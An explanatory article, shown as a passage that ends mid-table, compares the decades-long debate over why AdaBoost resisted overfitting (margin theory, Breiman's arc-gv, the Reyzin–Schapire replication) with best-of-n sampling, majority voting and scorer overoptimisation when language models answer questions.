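# What the dispute over boosting and overfitting teaches about best-of-n sampling and voting at inference time

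## Voting, selecting and two meanings of overfitting

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that combine many crude classifiers into one accurate one. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an item, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, dates from the 1990s. It adds one simple classifier, called a base classifier, in each round of training. The finished classifier labels a new item by a weighted vote of all the base classifiers.

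In later work on large language models, best-of-n sampling and majority voting leave the trained model unchanged. A system asks the model the same question many times. Best-of-n sampling then returns the answer with the highest score, while majority voting returns the most common answer. Researchers call this test-time or inference-time compute because the extra computation happens when a question arrives.

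Boosting uses more computation as the number of rounds grows, and best-of-n sampling and voting use more as the number of sampled answers grows. In both settings, researchers have worried that increasing this number too far makes results worse. AdaBoost, however, kept improving on new data after it had fitted its training data perfectly, and researchers argued for decades about why. The results for language models are mixed. Published work rarely compares the two histories, so any lesson carried from one to the other is an argument by analogy and depends on what the procedures do.

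### Training error, test error and overfitting

In a hypothetical collection of labelled emails, 90% of messages that contain the word "prize" are spam, and 90% of those that don't are legitimate. The exceptions follow no pattern. A spam filter that checks only for "prize" mislabels 10% of the collection, which is its training error, and will mislabel about 10% of next month's mail, which is its test error.

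A second filter stores the whole collection and gives each message the label of the most similar stored message. It makes no errors on the collection, because every stored message is most similar to itself, but it does worse than the one-word rule on new mail. If a new message and its closest stored match always agree on whether they mention a prize, the copied label is wrong whenever exactly one of the two messages is an exception, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

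The second filter overfits because it reproduces accidents of its training data, which cause errors on new data. Its training error is zero, down from 10% for the first filter, but its test error is 18%, up from 10%. Zero training error does not prove overfitting without evidence from the test error. AdaBoost was puzzling because its test error kept falling after its training error reached zero.

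### Five answers to one problem

Suppose we ask a language model what a €40 ticket costs after its price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. The right answer is €37.50. The reference model, which is the language model that generates the candidate answers, produces five solutions, and a separate program rates each between 0 and 1.

| Sample | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two changes cancel | €40 | 0.35 |
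| 2 | 40 × 1.25 = 50, and 50 × 0.75 = 37.50 | €37.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | The two changes cancel | €40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Up to 50, then a quarter of 50 comes off | €37.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Up 10, then down 10 | €40 | 0.40 |

Self-consistency voting does not use the scores. It samples n reasoned answers, groups them by final answer and returns the answer of the largest group. Here €40 wins by three votes to two, but it is wrong.

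Best-of-n samples n answers, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score, regardless of the counts. Here that is sample 2, which has the right answer. Reranking is another name for the same operation. Eugene Charniak and Mark Johnson used the term in 2005, before today's language models, for choosing among candidate grammatical analyses of a sentence.

A combined vote uses both kinds of information. Each voter casts a weighted vote for one label, and the label with the largest total wins. In AdaBoost the voters are the base classifiers, and training fixes their weights once for all future items. With sampled answers, the scores can be the weights. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) study this variant, weighted self-consistency, in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. In the example, €40 gets 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.05 and €37.50 gets 0.80 + 0.60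 = 1.40, so the combined vote is also right.

A sixth sample leaves out the price rise, takes 25% off €40 and arrives at €30, but it lays out its steps very clearly and scores 0.95. The plain vote still returns €40 and the combined vote still returns €37.50, while best-of-n switches from the right answer to €30.

Real data contain both kinds of error. Montgomery and colleagues tested an open model with 32 billion parameters on AIME2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right 51.9% of the time. Voting over 32 answers raised that to 66.6%, while best-of-32 with a small trained scorer raised it to 60.8%. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports the opposite ranking on Countdown, a number puzzle. That test also used 32 samples per problem, and it counted only problems where the samples included both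 right and wrong answers. Majority voting chose a wrong answer on 24.7% of these problems, and selection by a learned scorer did so on 3.1%. Which procedure does better therefore depends on how good the scorer is and how often the most common answer is right.

Voting also requires answers that can match. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so with code there may be no largest group to return. In *V1* (2026), a model instead picks the best of its own parallel solutions. On hard problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench-v6, this raised the success rate from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9%.

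### Scorer, true reward and coverage

A scorer is anything that rates or accepts candidates, such as the program that produced the scores in the table or unit tests for a piece of code. Some scorers are learned. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifiers trained on whether the final result is correct from verifiers trained on whether each step is correct. It also describes language models that act as judges and write out an assessment.

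The true reward is the quality one actually wants. For the ticket problem it is easy to state: 1 for €37.50 and 0 for anything else. For a summary or a piece of advice nobody can read it off directly, and developers estimate it from human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard model. Each response *y* to a prompt has an unobserved reward *r(y)*, and a person prefers response *a* to response *b* with probability

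σ(*r(a)* − *r(b)*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

If *a* is better by one unit, people choose it about 73% of the time. Fitting *r* to many such choices gives a reward model. The model is estimated from noisy and often inconsistent judgements, and the comparisons determine only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

Coverage is the probability that at least one of *n* candidates is correct, whether or not a scorer can identify it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, coverage is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem once in twenty tries has a coverage of 81% at 32 samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that applying this formula to the average success rate across a benchmark overestimates coverage, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of the problems one time in ten and the other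 half never. The average success rate is still one in twenty, but coverage at 32 samples is 48%.

A selection rule cannot score higher than coverage, and it usually scores lower. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes a small test on 100 held-out items. The samples contained a correct answer for 79 items, and voting and a verifier each selected a correct answer for 62.

### One word for two failures

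People sometimes say that best-of-n "overfits" its scorer when it picks a wrong answer with a high score, such as the €30 one. The scorer did not change between the fifth sample and the sixth. It would have given that tidy wrong solution 0.95 from the start, and more sampling only brought the solution into the pool. Best-of-n goes wrong because it searches for high scores and some high scores are mistakes, whereas the spam filter went wrong because its contents came from the accidents of a training set.

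This second failure becomes more likely as n grows, even when the scorer is good. Suppose one in a hundred answers from the reference model is wrong but scores higher than any correct answer would. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is about 5% with five samples and 63% with a hundred, and best-of-n returns a wrong answer whenever this happens. An ordinary accuracy check on typical answers would find the scorer at fault in only one case in a hundred, so it would understate how often best-of-n fails.

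*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* offers a compact way to write this down. In that 2026 paper the learned score is

*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*,

where *q* is the true acceptability of an output, *s* is some feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the two line up. The feature might be length, or a confident tone. Let α be 0.6. A sound but plain answer with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2 scores 0.62. A weaker one with *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 1.0 scores 0.70 and wins. The paper's own subject is reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to earn higher scores, but the arithmetic is the same when a system simply picks from a list.

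The damage is usually called overoptimisation, meaning that stronger selection keeps raising the reward model's score while the true reward falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this occurs in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. It recommends testing the finished system against held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts, because a high score from the reward model is not enough.

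The two failures can also occur in sequence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that a reward model, like any other learned model, can overfit its training data. This is the spam filter's failure, occurring in the scorer. Best-of-n then favors answers that the scorer overrates because of that overfitting.

### What grows, and what anyone fits

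| Method | What grows with more computation | What the method optimises | Fitting to labelled data | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | Rounds, and with them base classifiers | Agreement with the training labels | Yes: a new base classifier and its weight in every round | The vote reproduces accidents of the training data |
| Best-of-n | Candidates per question | The scorer's score | None as n grows; any training of the scorer happened earlier | A bad answer with a high score wins |
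| Self-consistency voting | Sampled answers per question | No outside score; the largest count wins | None | The most common answer is wrong |

Best-of-n fits no new parameters as n grows. The scorer that Montgomery and colleagues trained is the same at 2 samples as at 128. The textbook reason to expect AdaBoost to overfit is that each round makes the classifier more complex while the training data stay the same size. This has no direct counterpart in best-of-n.

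Boosting and best-of-n are still similar in that both can select something that does well by chance. Each round of boosting looks for a base classifier that does well on the training examples, and best-of-n looks for an answer that the scorer rates highly. But AdaBoost's rounds depend on each other, because each one concentrates on examples that earlier rounds got wrong, whereas the samples in best-of-n are drawn independently. Self-consistency voting is even less like boosting. According to Bay and Yearick, extra samples only make the vote settle more firmly on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Any claim that a finding about boosting applies to sampling therefore has to be argued case by case.

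### Sampling and selecting at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

In practice, these procedures are combined. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that a team at NVIDIA entered in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems worth seven points each. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, with no formal proof checker.

For each problem, three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model first produced a total of 384 attempts. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the system sent up to 16 of the best back with criticisms to produce 192 revised attempts, and it repeated this for at most eight rounds. Up to three finalists remained for each problem. Each received 48 marks from 0 to 7, and the system submitted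 the one with the highest mean. This last step is best-of-n with n of at most three, but the system as a whole does more than best-of-n because it also revises proofs.

In tests on 30 practice problems, the benefit of extra samples depended heavily on which version of the model produced them. Doubling the attempts from one version, from 128 to 256, raised the total score of the top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139 out of a possible 210. Adding 64 attempts from a second version, at about the same cost, raised it to 159.

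At the contest the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own judging had put the total at roughly 32. Moshkov and colleagues later had three models from other companies grade the proofs, and their total was also about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of model judges gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded one point for each proof. The researchers attribute this to a "shared blind spot" in model-based grading. The error was small, but more judgements of the same kind would probably not have removed it.

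The scorer's internal total of 32 was in effect a forecast of the official graders' score, which was 30 and stands here for the true reward. We can check the episodes from boosting and from inference-time selection in the same way, by comparing what theory predicted before anyone made the measurement with the result.

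## AdaBoost kept improving after it had fitted its training data

AdaBoost began as an answer to a theoretical question. The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had asked whether a learning method that does slightly better than guessing could be turned into one with any desired accuracy. According to *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999), Robert Schapire found the first efficient way to do this in 1989, and Yoav Freund found a faster one a year later. To use either method, you had to know in advance how far every base classifier would beat guessing, which is hard to know in practice. In 1995 they introduced AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", which measures each base classifier's error during training and adapts to it.

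### One round in numbers

In the simplest version there are two labels, +1 and −1, and *m* training examples. Every example has a weight, which starts at 1/*m*. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a base classifier on the weighted examples.
2. Add up the weights of the examples it mislabels. This sum is its weighted error, ε.
3. Give the base classifier a voting weight of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each mislabelled example by e^α and the weight of every other example by e^(−α), then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.

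After *T* rounds, the base classifiers vote, each weighted by its α. A base classifier that is only as accurate as a coin toss has ε = ½ and α = 0, so its vote has no effect.

Suppose there are ten emails, each with weight 0.1, and a base classifier labels an email spam if it contains the word "prize". It mislabels two of them, so ε = 0.2 and α = ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. Since e^α = 2, the weight of each mislabelled email doubles to 0.2, and the weight of each of the other eight halves to 0.05. The weights now sum to 0.8, and dividing by that sum gives 0.25 for each mislabelled email and 0.0625 for each of the others.

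The two mislabelled emails now carry exactly half of the total weight. *Arcing Classifiers* (Breiman, 1998) credits a referee with pointing out that this happens in every round. The "prize" rule has an error of one half on the new weights, so choosing it again would achieve nothing, and the next base classifier has to be different.

Suppose the second base classifier checks whether the sender is in the address book and mislabels three emails that the "prize" rule got right. The third counts exclamation marks and mislabels three emails that both earlier rules got right. The second and third classifiers have voting weights of 0.73 and 1.02, and the weight of each email changes as follows.

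| Emails | Mislabelled by | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Prize" rule | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 0.087 |
| 3 | Address-book rule | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.167 | 0.094 |
| 3 | Exclamation-mark rule | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.167 |
| 2 | None | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.022 |

At most one rule is wrong on any email, and any two rules outvote the third, so the training error is zero after three rounds. AdaBoost can still continue, because the weights for round 4 remain uneven and a fourth base classifier would concentrate on the three emails with weight 0.167.

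Freund and Schapire proved that the training error falls quickly if the base classifiers keep beating chance. The error is at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the weighted error of that round's base classifier. If ε is 40% in every round, each round multiplies this bound by about 0.98. After 475 rounds the bound is below 1/16,000, so the combined classifier makes no mistakes on a training set of 16,000 examples.

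### Why more rounds should have hurt

A low training error is useful only if it carries over to new data. In a paper published in 1997, Freund and Schapire showed that, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + Õ(√(*Td*/*m*)).

Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, and *d* is the VC dimension of the base classifiers, a standard measure of complexity. It is the largest number of points that the base classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, say each base classifier compares the number of exclamation marks in a message with some cut-off and labels the messages on one side, either above or below, as spam. Such classifiers can label two messages with different counts in all four ways. With three messages, no cut-off separates the middle one from both of the others, so *d* is 2.

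A vote of *T* base classifiers can fit roughly *T* times as many arbitrary labels as one base classifier, which is why *T* multiplies *d* in the formula. More rounds lower the training error until it reaches zero, but √(*Td*/*m*) keeps growing after that. Going from 5 rounds to 1,000 multiplies that term by about 14.

An upper limit on the error cannot show that the error will rise, because the true error may stay far below the limit. Researchers still read it as a forecast. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Boosting the Margin* that the analysis "predicts that the test error eventually will increase" as the vote takes in more base classifiers. The prediction agreed with Occam's razor, the principle that among rules that fit the data equally well, the simplest should do best on new data. It also agreed with some of the evidence, since Freund and Schapire acknowledge that boosting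 sometimes overfits when run for too long.

### Stopping at zero training error

Schapire and colleagues credit Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes with first observing that test error often does not rise, and J. Ross Quinlan and Leo Breiman with observing it later. Quinlan and Breiman also tried stopping as soon as the training error reached zero, which would be the sensible policy if the forecast were right.

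In *Bagging, Boosting, and C4.5* (1996), Quinlan applied AdaBoost to C4.5, Quinlan's program for learning decision trees, which label an item by applying a sequence of tests to it. Quinlan tried stopping once the combined classifier made no training mistakes, reasoning that further rounds would add complexity and could not improve the fit, but this lowered accuracy on most of the datasets. Boosting had also done worse than a single tree on some datasets, which researchers had attributed to overfitting. Quinlan doubted this explanation, partly because the loss of accuracy could appear after very few rounds, and noted that much of boosting's benefit "seems to be caused by overfitting".

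Breiman made the same comparison with CART, another program for learning decision trees. On average, AdaBoost needed no more than about five trees to reach zero training error. Continuing to 50 trees lowered the test error on all nine datasets. It fell from 7.9% to 3.4% on letter images, from 12.6% to 8.8% on satellite images and from 5.3% to 1.1% on heart data. Breiman concluded that AdaBoost has to run "far past the point of zero training set error" to perform best.

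Bagging, Breiman's earlier method, draws random samples from the training data with replacement, trains a tree on each sample and takes a plain vote. Unlike AdaBoost, it does not concentrate on hard examples, because all the samples come from the same distribution. Bagging took between 15 and 55 trees to reach zero training error on the five datasets where Breiman measured this. When both methods stopped at zero training error, bagging had the lower test error on four of the five. AdaBoost's speed in fitting the training data therefore could not explain its success. Breiman wrote that it was fairly clear why bagging works, but not why AdaBoost does.

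### The letter experiment

The experiment that became the standard illustration used randomly distorted images of capital letters from 20 fonts. Each image was described by 16 numbers. Schapire and colleagues trained on 16,000 images and tested on another 4,000, using C4.5 to build the decision trees.

| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Mistakes in 4,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One C4.5 tree | Not given | 13.8% | 552 |
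| Bagging, 1,000 trees | Near zero | 6.6% | 264 |
| AdaBoost, 5 trees | 0% | 8.4% | 336 |
| AdaBoost, 1,000 trees | 0% | 3.1% | 124 |

The 5-tree and 1,000-tree versions of AdaBoost fit the training data equally well, but the 5-tree version makes almost three times as many mistakes on new letters. Occam's razor favours the 5-tree version because it is far simpler. The 1,000-tree version contains more than two million tree nodes, over a hundred for every training image.

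The 1997 bound could not have given a useful number here. With 1,000 rounds and 16,000 examples, *Td*/*m* equals *d*/16, so ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound passes 100% once *d* exceeds 16. Trees with about 2,000 nodes each have a much larger *d*. The bound could only indicate that test error would rise with more rounds, but on these data the error fell.

### What the training error leaves out

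Training error measures how often the vote is wrong, but not how close the votes are. Schapire and colleagues measured closeness with the margin, which is the share of votes for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong label, with the voting weights rescaled to sum to 1. The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the vote is right. If an image of an O gets 45% of the votes for O, 40% for Q and 15% for other letters, the classifier labels it correctly with a margin of only 0.05.

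In the email example, the "prize" rule has 28% of the voting weight, the address-book rule 30% and the exclamation-mark rule 42%. The weighted vote labels all ten emails correctly, but by different margins. The two emails that every rule gets right have a margin of 1. Those that the "prize" rule mislabels have 72% of the vote for the correct label and 28% against, a margin of 0.43. The margin is 0.40 for the emails that the address-book rule mislabels and only 0.17 for the three that the exclamation-mark rule mislabels.

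These three emails also have the largest weights in round 4. Step 4 shrinks an example's weight exponentially as the votes in its favour accumulate, so the examples with the smallest margins always have the largest weights, whether or not the vote already labels them correctly. AdaBoost therefore continues to raise small margins after the training error has reached zero.

The same thing happened with the letters. After round 5, every training image had the right label, but 7.7% of them, about 1,230 images, had margins below 0.5, and by round 100 none did. AdaBoost raised the low margins partly by reducing the highest ones, which ended up well short of 1. With bagging, as many as half of the examples reached a margin of 1, but more stayed close to zero than with AdaBoost.

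Schapire and colleagues also proved that, with two labels, AdaBoost makes the share of training examples with small margins shrink exponentially with the number of rounds. The result assumes that every base classifier has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ, for some fixed γ above zero, and it applies to margins of θ or less, for any θ below γ. In practice the weighted errors tend to drift up towards ½ as the examples get harder. The researchers left open when that drift is slow enough for the result to remain useful.

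### Replacing a large vote with a small one

The central theorem of *Boosting the Margin* connects margins to test error. Its proof first shows that if most margins are large, a vote of 1,000 trees behaves almost like a vote of far fewer trees. It then applies Occam's razor to the smaller vote.

For two labels, +1 and −1, let *f*(*x*) be the weighted average of the base classifiers' outputs on an item *x*, with the weights summing to 1. If the correct label is *y*, the margin is *y f*(*x*). Suppose we draw *N* base classifiers at random with replacement, choosing each with probability equal to its weight. Let *g*(*x*) be the unweighted average of their outputs.

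On any given item, the expected value of *g* is exactly *f*, and a single *g* is unlikely to be far off. By the Chernoff bound, the probability that the margin under *g* exceeds the margin under *f* by more than θ/2 is at most e^(−*N*θ²/8). For θ = 0.5, this is 4.4% when *N* = 100 and 0.2% when *N* = 200. The same bound applies to errors in the other direction.

When the full vote *f* mislabels a new item, its margin there is zero or less. The margin under *g* is then at most θ/2, except in the rare draws where *g* is far off. This gives

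test error of *f* ≤ probability that *g* has a margin of at most θ/2 on a new item + e^(−*N*θ²/8).

If there are |*H*| possible base classifiers, there are at most |*H*|^*N* small votes of *N* classifiers each, however many rounds AdaBoost ran. For any one small vote fixed in advance, the share of training examples with a margin of at most θ/2 will probably be close to the share among new items. Since the list of small votes is finite and does not depend on the training data, the two shares are probably close for every vote on the list at once. The allowance for error only has to grow with the logarithm of the list's length, which is at most *N* ln |*H*|.

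It remains to get back from *g* to *f* on the training data, where anyone can compute the margins of *f* directly. If *f* has a margin above θ on a training example, *g* rarely has a margin of θ/2 or less there. Adding up the pieces gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin ≤ θ + 2e^(−*N*θ²/8) + √( ln(*N*(*N* + 1)²|*H*|^*N*/δ) / (2*m*) ).

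The number *N* exists only in the proof, so we may choose it freely. A larger *N* makes the small vote more faithful to the full one, but it also lengthens the list. Schapire and colleagues set *N* to (4/θ²) ln(*m*/ln |*H*|), rounded up, and obtain

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin ≤ θ + O( √( (log *m* · log |*H*| / θ² + log(1/δ)) / *m* ) ).

The number of rounds *T* does not appear in the theorem's bound. The theorem covers every weighted vote, including those that bagging produces, and holds for all positive values of θ at once. The same sampling argument applies to votes over a language model's answers, which are actually drawn at random.

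A second version covers infinite families of base classifiers, such as trees that compare measurements with cut-offs. The term added to the margin share is now Õ(√(*d*/(*m*θ²))). In the 1997 bound it was Õ(√(*Td*/*m*)), so 1/θ² replaces *T*. If nearly all margins exceed 0.5, θ can be set to 0.5, which makes 1/θ² equal to 4 even when the vote contains 1,000 trees. Small margins require a smaller θ, however, and halving θ increases the term about as much as losing three quarters of the training data.

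### How loose the bound is

With 16,000 two-label examples, a million possible base classifiers, δ = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, the proof uses a small vote of 113 base classifiers, and the terms the theorem adds to the margin share total about 28 percentage points. With θ = 0.25 they total about 50, so the guarantee is no better than tossing a coin. Schapire and colleagues use the same δ and number of possible base classifiers in their own plots.

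These figures make the bound look tighter than it would be for the actual letter problem, which has 26 labels and vastly more than a million possible trees of that size. AdaBoost's measured error was 3.1%. Schapire and colleagues described their bounds as "too loose to give practical quantitative predictions" and said that they become meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples. Their claim was qualitative, that the bound improves as margins grow and does not get worse merely because the vote contains more trees.

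Their evidence that margins track test error came from a single run of each method on each of three datasets. With C4.5 as the base learner, boosting and bagging both ended with at least 99% accuracy on the training data. Boosting had lower test error and far fewer training examples with margins near zero, as the theory suggests.

Results were less straightforward for decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, because boosting them never produced large margins. The researchers suggested that this presumably did little harm to the test error because stumps are much simpler than full trees. The theorem allows for this trade-off, but its bounds were too loose to show whether simplicity made up for the small margins. That makes the explanation harder to refute, because either large margins or simple base classifiers can account for a good result.

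### Variance and the limits of averaging

Breiman offered a different explanation, that AdaBoost works by reducing variance. He divided a classifier's avoidable error into bias and variance. Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of a particular training set. A vote among classifiers trained on many different training sets would remove it and leave only the bias. On artificial data with three classes of waveform, a single CART tree had a bias of 1.7% and a variance of 14.1%. Fifty rounds of AdaBoost reduced the variance to 3.6%, while bagging reduced it only to 5.3%. AdaBoost did little for linear discriminant analysis, which has hardly any variance to remove because it changes so little from one training set to the next.

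Stumps were also hard to explain on Breiman's account. On ringnorm, another of Breiman's artificial datasets, Schapire and colleagues found that boosting reduced the error of stumps from 40.6% to 12.2%. By Breiman's definitions, bias fell from 32.3% to 2.7%, while variance rose slightly, from 6.7% to 8.0%. They did not check whether the rise was statistically significant, but the fall in bias is too large for variance reduction to be the whole explanation.

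Schapire and colleagues also constructed an example to counter the intuition that voting merely smooths out its members' errors and so cannot overfit. Its vote includes two classifiers for each training example. One gives the correct label at that example and the opposite label everywhere else. The other gives that example's label, +1 or −1, everywhere.

This vote labels all *m* training examples correctly but ties at every point outside the training set. It has memorised its data, much like the spam filter that stores its whole collection, even though the base classifiers have a VC dimension of only 2. The problem is visible in the margins, which are all only 1/*m*. According to Schapire and colleagues, AdaBoost would slowly arrive at a combination of this kind if it had only such classifiers.

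### Prediction and explanation

It is hard to credit either bound with a prediction, because both appeared in print after the 1996 experiments by Drucker and Cortes and by Quinlan. The 1997 bound used techniques that Eric Baum and David Haussler had published in 1989, so it is better described as the standard expectation, worked out for boosting. Schapire and colleagues designed the margin explanation, which they presented in a 1997 conference version of *Boosting the margin*, to account for a pattern they already knew about.

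The theorem proves that large margins guarantee a low test error if the training set is big enough. It does not prove that growing margins caused the fall from 8.4% to 3.1% on the letters. A guarantee that the error is below 28% would also have been true if the error had risen from 3.1% to 8.4%. The case that growing margins caused the fall rested on margins and test error improving together.

Schapire and colleagues used the theory to make predictions about cases that nobody had yet measured. They inferred that boosting should do badly only when there is too little data for the complexity of the base classifiers, or when their weighted errors rise too quickly. They added that boosting often succeeds even where the theory gives no guarantee. In 1999 Freund and Schapire reported failures of the expected kinds and found that boosting was especially vulnerable to noisy data. Mease and Wyner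 (2008) quote both sides from 2000, when Freund and Schapire wrote of a "relative (but not complete) immunity to overfitting" and Breiman wrote that AdaBoost "almost never overfits".

If margins explain the test error, an algorithm that achieves larger margins than AdaBoost with equally complex base classifiers should do at least as well on new data. Breiman built such an algorithm, arc-gv, as a more demanding test of this explanation.

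## Breiman's test of the margin explanation

In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, Breiman (1999) compared arc-gv with AdaBoost. Arc-gv achieved larger margins on the training data but made more mistakes on new data. Researchers have since argued about whether this refutes the margin explanation, and in the process have proved a series of new bounds, the latest in July 2026.

### How arc-gv raises the smallest margin

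Breiman described learning as a game between two players. The first picks a training example. The second picks a weighted vote of base classifiers and receives that vote's margin on the example as a score. The first player will always pick the example with the smallest margin, so the second does best by making the smallest margin as large as possible. Arc-gv converges to a vote that does this.

It differs from AdaBoost only in the voting weight it gives to each new base classifier. It takes AdaBoost's weight, ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), and subtracts a second term:

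α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

where ε is the weighted error of the new base classifier and ρ is the smallest margin that the vote has reached so far. Breiman also kept α between 0 and 1. The upper limit matters at the start, because a single base classifier that makes any mistake has ρ = −1, and the formula would then give the next one an infinite weight.

In the email example, the smallest margin after three rounds was 0.17. Suppose the best base classifier for round 4 has a weighted error of 40%. AdaBoost gives it a voting weight of 0.20, while arc-gv gives it 0.03.

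Arc-gv takes such a small step because the smallest margin has little room left to rise. The new base classifier is right on 60% of the examples by weight, so its average margin under those weights is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. No vote can have a higher average than the best base classifier, and the smallest margin cannot exceed the average. The smallest margin is already 0.17, so it can rise by at most 0.03. As this gap closes, arc-gv's voting weights shrink towards zero.

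*Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) proves how quickly arc-gv's smallest margin reaches its largest possible value. AdaBoost's smallest margin can stay well below that value even if AdaBoost finds the best base classifier in every round.

### A sharper bound and a worse result

Breiman also proved a bound that depends only on the smallest margin. Let θ be that margin, *m* the number of training examples and |*H*| the number of possible base classifiers. Leaving out constants and the failure probability δ, the 1998 bound is then

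√( ln *m* · ln |*H*| / (θ²*m*) ),

and Breiman's is

ln *m* · ln |*H*| / (θ²*m*).

Breiman's bound is the square of the 1998 bound, so it is smaller whenever the 1998 bound is below 1. If the 1998 bound was a reason to think that margins control test error, Breiman's was a better reason to think that the smallest margin does. Arc-gv should then have been the most accurate boosting algorithm.

Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds with CART trees, pruning every tree to the same number of leaves. AdaBoost had the lower test error in almost every case. Arc-gv had improved other margins as well as the smallest one. According to *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019), its margins were better than AdaBoost's on 98% of the training data.

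In the abstract, Breiman concluded only that the explanation of Schapire and colleagues "is not complete". The full paper apparently went further. Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, quote Breiman's remark that both bounds are "greater than one in all practical cases", which leaves much room for other influences on the error. A bound above 100% is compatible with any result, so the experiments challenged the inference that whatever appears in the bound must be what makes AdaBoost accurate, without contradicting either theorem.

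### The replication

Seven years later, Reyzin and Schapire repeated the comparison in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). They used five two-label datasets: breast cancer cases, radar signals from the ionosphere, handwritten 1s and 7s, handwritten 4s and 9s, and DNA splice sites. The base classifiers were CART trees with 16 leaves, as in Breiman's most convincing runs. At 100 rounds, arc-gv's margins were not significantly higher, so they ran both algorithms for 500. The table gives averages over ten random splits into training and test data.

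| Dataset | Test examples | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 69 | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 36 | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| 1s and 7s | 5,000 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
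| 4s and 9s | 5,000 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
| Splice sites | 2,175 | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Arc-gv had a larger minimum margin and a higher test error than AdaBoost on all five datasets. Its margins were also higher across the whole distribution, so Breiman's main finding held up. The gap in test error looks largest on ionosphere, but with 36 test examples it comes to about 1.2 mistakes per trial for AdaBoost and 2.8 for arc-gv. The result for 1s and 7s is more reliable, with about 48 mistakes in 5,000 for AdaBoost and 88 for arc-gv.

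Reyzin and Schapire attributed the result to the depth of the trees, measured as the number of tests on the longest path from the root to a leaf. Breiman had fixed the number of leaves to keep complexity equal, but trees with 16 leaves can have very different shapes. There are about 9.7 million possible shapes with no limit on depth, and only one if no path may have more than four tests. Arc-gv produced deeper trees on every dataset. Deeper trees use longer and more specialised series of tests, which makes overfitting more likely.

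As further evidence, Reyzin and Schapire measured how much worse the individual trees did on test data than on training data. This gap was slightly larger for arc-gv on all five datasets. It was 4.1 percentage points against AdaBoost's 3.5 on breast cancer, 9.9 against 8.9 on ionosphere, and 2.0 against 1.9 on 1s and 7s. Arc-gv's individual trees were still more accurate on test data than AdaBoost's. Reyzin and Schapire called this curious but noted that more accurate trees do not necessarily produce a more accurate vote.

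The explanation works least well for 1s and 7s, where the two algorithms built trees of almost the same depth, with almost the same gap, but arc-gv still made nearly twice as many mistakes.

### The same comparison with stumps

Decision stumps have a single split, so neither algorithm can make them more complex. Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms with stumps for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials.

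| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Average margin, AdaBoost | Average margin, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29% | 4.15% | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Ionosphere | 9.58% | 10.27% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1s and 7s | 1.10% | 1.12% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 4s and 9s | 6.28% | 6.38% | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
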